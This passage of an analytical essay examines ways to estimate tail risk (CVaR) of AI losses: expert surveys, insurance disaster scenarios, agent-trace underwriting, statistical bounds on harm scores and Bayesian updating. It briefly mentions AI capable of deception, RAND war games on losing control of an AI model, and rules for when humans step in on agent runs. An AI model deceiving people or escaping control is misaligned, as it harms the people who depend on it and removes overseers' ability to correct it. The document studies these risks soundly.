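In the copula version, using AI everywhere gives the lowest VaR but the highest CVaR. The ranking also depends on how the stages are linked. Using AI only for picking lowers the CVaR by 11% with the copula and raises it by 28% with the Markov chain.

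The example's copula total appears to add percentage forecasting errors to picking and delivery times, even though the units differ. The "extreme" forecasting errors assigned to AI are also smaller on average than its ordinary errors, at only 3.7 compared with about 8 in size.

ε has to come from judgement because the borrowed data don't measure it. Suppose extreme failures cost $50 million on average and the next-worst cases cost $1 million. The 95% CVaR is then about $21 million if ε is 2%, $11 million if it is 1% and $6 million if it is 0.5%.

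Perrier suggests refitting the distribution or doing a Bayesian update as AI data arrive, then checking the fit with a standard test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For a lookalike fixed in advance, this test rejects the match at the 5% significance level if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of observations. If AI differs from the lookalike only through a 2% chance of extreme failure, the true gap is at most 0.02, and the threshold doesn't fall to 0.02 until n is about 4,600. The Anderson–Darling test, which Perrier also mentions, gives more weight to the tails. But no test can detect a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet, so a good match mostly shows that ordinary cases are alike.

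### Expert judgement

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing other people's anonymous ratings and reasons. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming cost-effective safeguards.

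The answers describe the harm from one risk over five years, so they are not a severity distribution for incidents. A 90% CVaR calculated from them is the average harm in the worst 10% of possible five-year periods.

For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the experts gave "catastrophic" an average of 21.5 points under current practices. The worst 10% of outcomes are therefore all catastrophic, so the 90% CVaR depends entirely on the loss assigned to a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's criteria put catastrophic financial losses between $100 billion and over $10 trillion.

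| Value given to "catastrophic" | 90% CVaR, current practices (21.5%) | 90% CVaR, with safeguards (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |

Safeguards nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe without changing the CVaR. The CVaR is also the same for all 18 risks that the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it can't rank them. Nor does it reflect the survey's sampling error, since every value in the 95% interval for the 21.5% figure (16.9% to 26.4%) gives the same CVaR.

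A lower level, such as 75%, works better. With catastrophes valued at $100 billion, the CVaR at that level is about $86 billion under current practices and roughly $50 billion with safeguards. The result still depends just as much on the value assigned to a catastrophe.

The assumed cost of a catastrophe also matters for risks with a lower chance of one. A made-up example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* assigns a 5% probability to "catastrophic" and 15% to "severe", so the worst 10% of outcomes is half catastrophic and half severe. If a severe outcome costs $1 billion, the 90% CVaR is about $50 billion when a catastrophe costs $100 billion, and about $500 billion when it costs $1 trillion.

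Many of these answers are also hard to express in dollars. The experts rated each risk by its most severe type of harm, so "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot tests, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". If the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities were a tenth as high, at 2.15% instead of 21.5%, the 90% CVaR would fall from $100 billion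 to about $22 billion, again assuming that severe outcomes cost $1 billion.

Averaging the experts' answers can hide disagreement, which the survey found was greatest about catastrophes. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone gave roughly that figure, or that half gave 43% and the rest gave zero. The average distribution has the same 90% CVaR in both cases, although half of the divided group would put it far lower. An analyst should calculate a CVaR for each expert and show the spread.

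The survey can't give a CVaR for AI as a whole either, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if the catastrophes always happened together.

### Pricing imaginary disasters

Carpenter's proposal for AI copies the yearly "data call" of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The Treasury describes an attack in detail, and insurers work out what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. The scenario gives the crash coordinates and assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours.

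Insurers report the total loss, how much of it exceeds their deductibles and how much the government would pay. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses came to more than $240 billion.

A data call produces a loss for one event, which isn't enough for a CVaR. A catastrophe model adds many more events and gives each a yearly probability. Suppose a very simple model of AI disasters has three, and no more than one can happen in a year:

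| Invented event | Yearly chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long outage of a widely used model | 2% | $5 billion |
| Faulty update that corrupts customers' data | 0.5% | $50 billion |
| Collapse of critical infrastructure | 0.1% | $250 billion |

The worst 1% of years contain all of the infrastructure collapses, all of the faulty updates and some of the outages. The 99% CVaR of the yearly loss is (0.1 × 250 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × 5)/1, or $52 billion. Doubling either the chance of an infrastructure collapse or the loss from one raises the CVaR to about $77 billion. Leaving out infrastructure collapses lowers it to about $28 billion.

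Insurers are well placed to estimate what an event would cost them, but they have no special knowledge of how likely an infrastructure collapse is, and collecting many replies doesn't fix this. Carpenter reports that Moody's, a risk analytics firm, is developing a tool that sorts data-call losses into the required categories. If many insurers came to rely on the same model, their estimates could agree closely and all be wrong.

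Carpenter accepts that AI disasters may be harder to specify than terrorist attacks, because one failure could set off others across the world, but he replies that insurers already know how to estimate many of the resulting losses, such as those from a large cyberattack. He also argues that nobody can tell which scenarios are workable until insurers try them, and that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001. These are good reasons to run the exercise, especially because a detailed scenario can reveal weaknesses even when the loss estimate is poor. But assigning probabilities to the scenarios would remain a problem, as it was for banks when they used scenarios for operational risk.

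Carpenter mentions war games at RAND about losing control of an AI model, though such war games don't systematically estimate financial losses. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has run disaster scenarios for decades, and 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. Trout and colleagues include catastrophe modelling among the eight parts of their plan for AI insurance.

CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, has published a framework for anticipating which types of insurance AI losses will affect. The company points out that AI can cause harm through flawed output while working as designed, with no attacker. Scenarios adapted from cyber insurance could easily miss such cases.

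### Records of agent runs

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* starts from traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did during a task. Its method, trace-economic underwriting, turns each trace into an expected insured loss:

1. Sort each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
2. Score the action on how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the log would link it to any harm. Multiply the result by a score for irreversibility, so that merely reading a file scores zero.
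3. Combine 60% of the average action score with 40% of the 80% CVaR of the action scores, so that one dangerous action can dominate the result.
4. Convert this into a probability of failure, multiply by an assumed loss for that customer and task, and apply the policy's deductible and limit.

The premium then has a charge for the average loss and a charge for the tail:

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + λ × 95% CVaR + $50 for administration.

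The insurer chooses λ. In simulated portfolios with no other capital or reinsurance, premiums covered claims 24% of the time when λ was 0.3 and 80% when it was 1. The higher charge also drove away customers.

In the paper's worked example, an agent edits some code and then updates a live database, with $29,200 at stake. The paper gives a 22.1% chance of failure, an expected loss of $6,453, a 95% CVaR of about $18,327 and, with λ at 0.3, a premium of $12,324. This CVaR is too low, because if 22.1% of such runs fail and cost $29,200 on average, the worst 5% must cost at least that much on average.

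The calculation also uses only the worst of the agent's ten actions for the 80% CVaR, which should average the worst two. Correcting this lowers the chance of failure to 13%. With both corrections the premium is at least $12,800, so the two errors almost cancel out.

The main test used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks for AI agents. The study compared several rules for deciding when a person should step in:

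| Rule | Share of runs with an intervention | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Step in for any database, payment or delete action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Step in when a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Step in when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule gives the 72% cut in CVaR that the paper reports, but only the agents' actions in this calculation are real. The runs were already complete, so nobody stepped in, and the result depends on an assumption about how much of the loss an intervention would have prevented. However well the rule chose which runs to stop, CVaR couldn't fall by 72% unless interventions were assumed to prevent at least 72% of the loss in some of the runs. The rule is also judged by much the same loss estimates that it relies on.

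The loss sizes are assumptions too. The method assigns an imaginary customer to each trace, with average assets ranging from $2,000, for a customer that mostly looks up information, to $250,000, for a financial business. The researchers checked the general scale of losses against 31 public cases, few of which involved AI agents.

Each trace also gets an expected loss instead of an actual one, which can hide most of the tail. If 1,000 runs each had a 1% chance of losing $1 million, every run would have an expected loss of $10,000, and the 95% CVaR of those figures would also be $10,000. The 95% CVaR of the actual losses would be $200,000.

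In an audit of 300 traces to check whether the labels seemed reasonable, a second expert reviewed suggested labels and accepted 295 unchanged. Reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss for only 54% of the traces and partly endorsed it for the rest. Seeing a suggested answer first tends to increase agreement. The paper also states that the audit did not confirm the size of the losses.

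The researchers also recalculated the results 500 times with altered severities, review costs and action classes. This tests how much modest errors in the assumptions affect the results, but it can't show whether the whole loss scale is wrong.

The traces are also only a weak guide to failure. On 5,000 SWE-smith runs, the trace model ranked a failed run above a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reasonably describes its results as evidence about which policies do better, and warns against treating them as final insurance rates. The results suggest that reviewing selected runs is more efficient than reviewing every use of a risky tool, at least for coding agents and under these rules.

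### Bounds from test outputs

A developer can get a firmer guarantee by measuring something narrower, such as a harm score between 0 and 1 for each output of a language model. Because the score has a maximum, the developer can use test results to put an upper bound on the score's CVaR without assuming anything about the shape of the tail.

One simple bound uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With n independent test prompts and 95% confidence, the true share of outputs above any score is at most d higher than the share in the test, where

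d = √(ln 20/(2n)).

We get the bound by assuming that a share d of all outputs has the maximum score of 1 and filling the rest of the tail with the worst test scores. If the worst 10% of test outputs all score 0.2, the plug-in CVaR is 0.2 at every level from 90% upwards.

| Test prompts | d | Upper bound on 90% CVaR | Upper bound on 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.51 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.30 | 1 |
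| 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

A bound of 1 is useless, because no score can be higher. Other methods give tighter bounds in the tail, but they can't do much better than 0.44 for the 99% CVaR with 1,000 prompts. If 0.3% of outputs had the maximum score, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none of them in the test.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses such bounds to choose system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It keeps only the prompts whose upper bound on CVaR, or another risk measure, is below a chosen limit. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses human ratings to calibrate automatic scores that differ from people's judgements, so that the tail risk measured by people stays below a limit with high confidence.

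These guarantees apply to the scores, not to dollar losses, and they usually hold only if the test prompts represent real use. They can fail if the users change or someone finds a new way to attack the model. An insurer that limits each claim to $10 million could apply the same method to its payments, because no payment can exceed the limit. But it would need to know what payment each test output would cause.

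### Combining judgement with incidents

A Bayesian estimate can combine these inputs with the few incidents on record. Splitting the tail into parts helps because different sources inform different parts. An analyst can first estimate the share of incidents above some high threshold from experts or lookalikes, and the size of those losses from scenarios. The recorded incidents then update whichever estimate they are relevant to.

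Suppose an expert panel thinks that 2% of AI incidents cost more than $100 million, and an analyst gives this view the weight of 100 incidents. That is the same as starting with two imaginary losses above the threshold and 98 below it. If a database then adds 200 real incidents with known losses, one of them above $100 million, the updated estimate is (2 + 1)/(100 + 200), or 1%.

Before updating, the analyst should check that the initial view is compatible with the data. Under this view, about four losses above $100 million are expected in 200 incidents, but there is a 26% chance of one or none, so the record doesn't contradict it.

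Losses above $100 million make up exactly the worst 1%, so if they average $500 million, the 99% CVaR is $500 million. The next table varies the inputs and assumes that the next-worst losses average $50 million.

| Initial view of the share above $100 million | Updated share | 99% CVaR if those losses average $500 million | 99% CVaR if they average $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, with the weight of 100 incidents | 0.37% | $215 million | $765 million |
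| 2%, with the weight of 20 incidents | 0.64% | $336 million | $1.3 billion |
| 2%, with the weight of 100 incidents | 1.0% | $500 million | $2.0 billion |

The results differ by a factor of nine. An analyst should publish a table like this alongside the main estimate and say where each input came from. The table should change inputs together as well as one at a time, since the most extreme results here come from combinations. The size of the largest losses is the input to investigate next, because the assumption about it changes the CVaR by a factor of about four, while the initial view changes it by less than three.

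More incidents would reduce the influence of the initial view about the share of large losses much faster than the uncertainty about their average size. With 2,000 incidents, ten of them above $100 million, all three initial views give an updated share of between 0.48% and 0.57%. But the CVaR would still be almost four times as high with an average large loss of $2 billion as with $500 million, unless the ten large losses were enough to estimate the average reliably. If the tail is heavy, ten would be too few, and a prior on the tail index would have a large effect.

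Each loss borrowed from another field should be given less weight than an AI loss, or the borrowed data will outweigh the AI incidents. For example, 10,000 cyber losses, each counted as one-hundredth of an AI loss, have the same total weight as 100 AI incidents. No formula gives the right weight, so the sensitivity table should include a range of weights too.

The sources may also overlap. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, many co-authors also took part as experts. Two of the co-authors, Mylius and Trout, have analysed AI incident records. Experts also read about prominent incidents that appear in the databases. Treating their opinions and the incidents as separate evidence would count some information twice.

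The incident record can do very little to correct a mistaken view of the most extreme outcomes. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a catastrophe over five years is equally likely to be 21.5%, the experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities, or a tenth of that. Five years without a catastrophe would lower the probability that the higher figure is right only from 50% to 45%.
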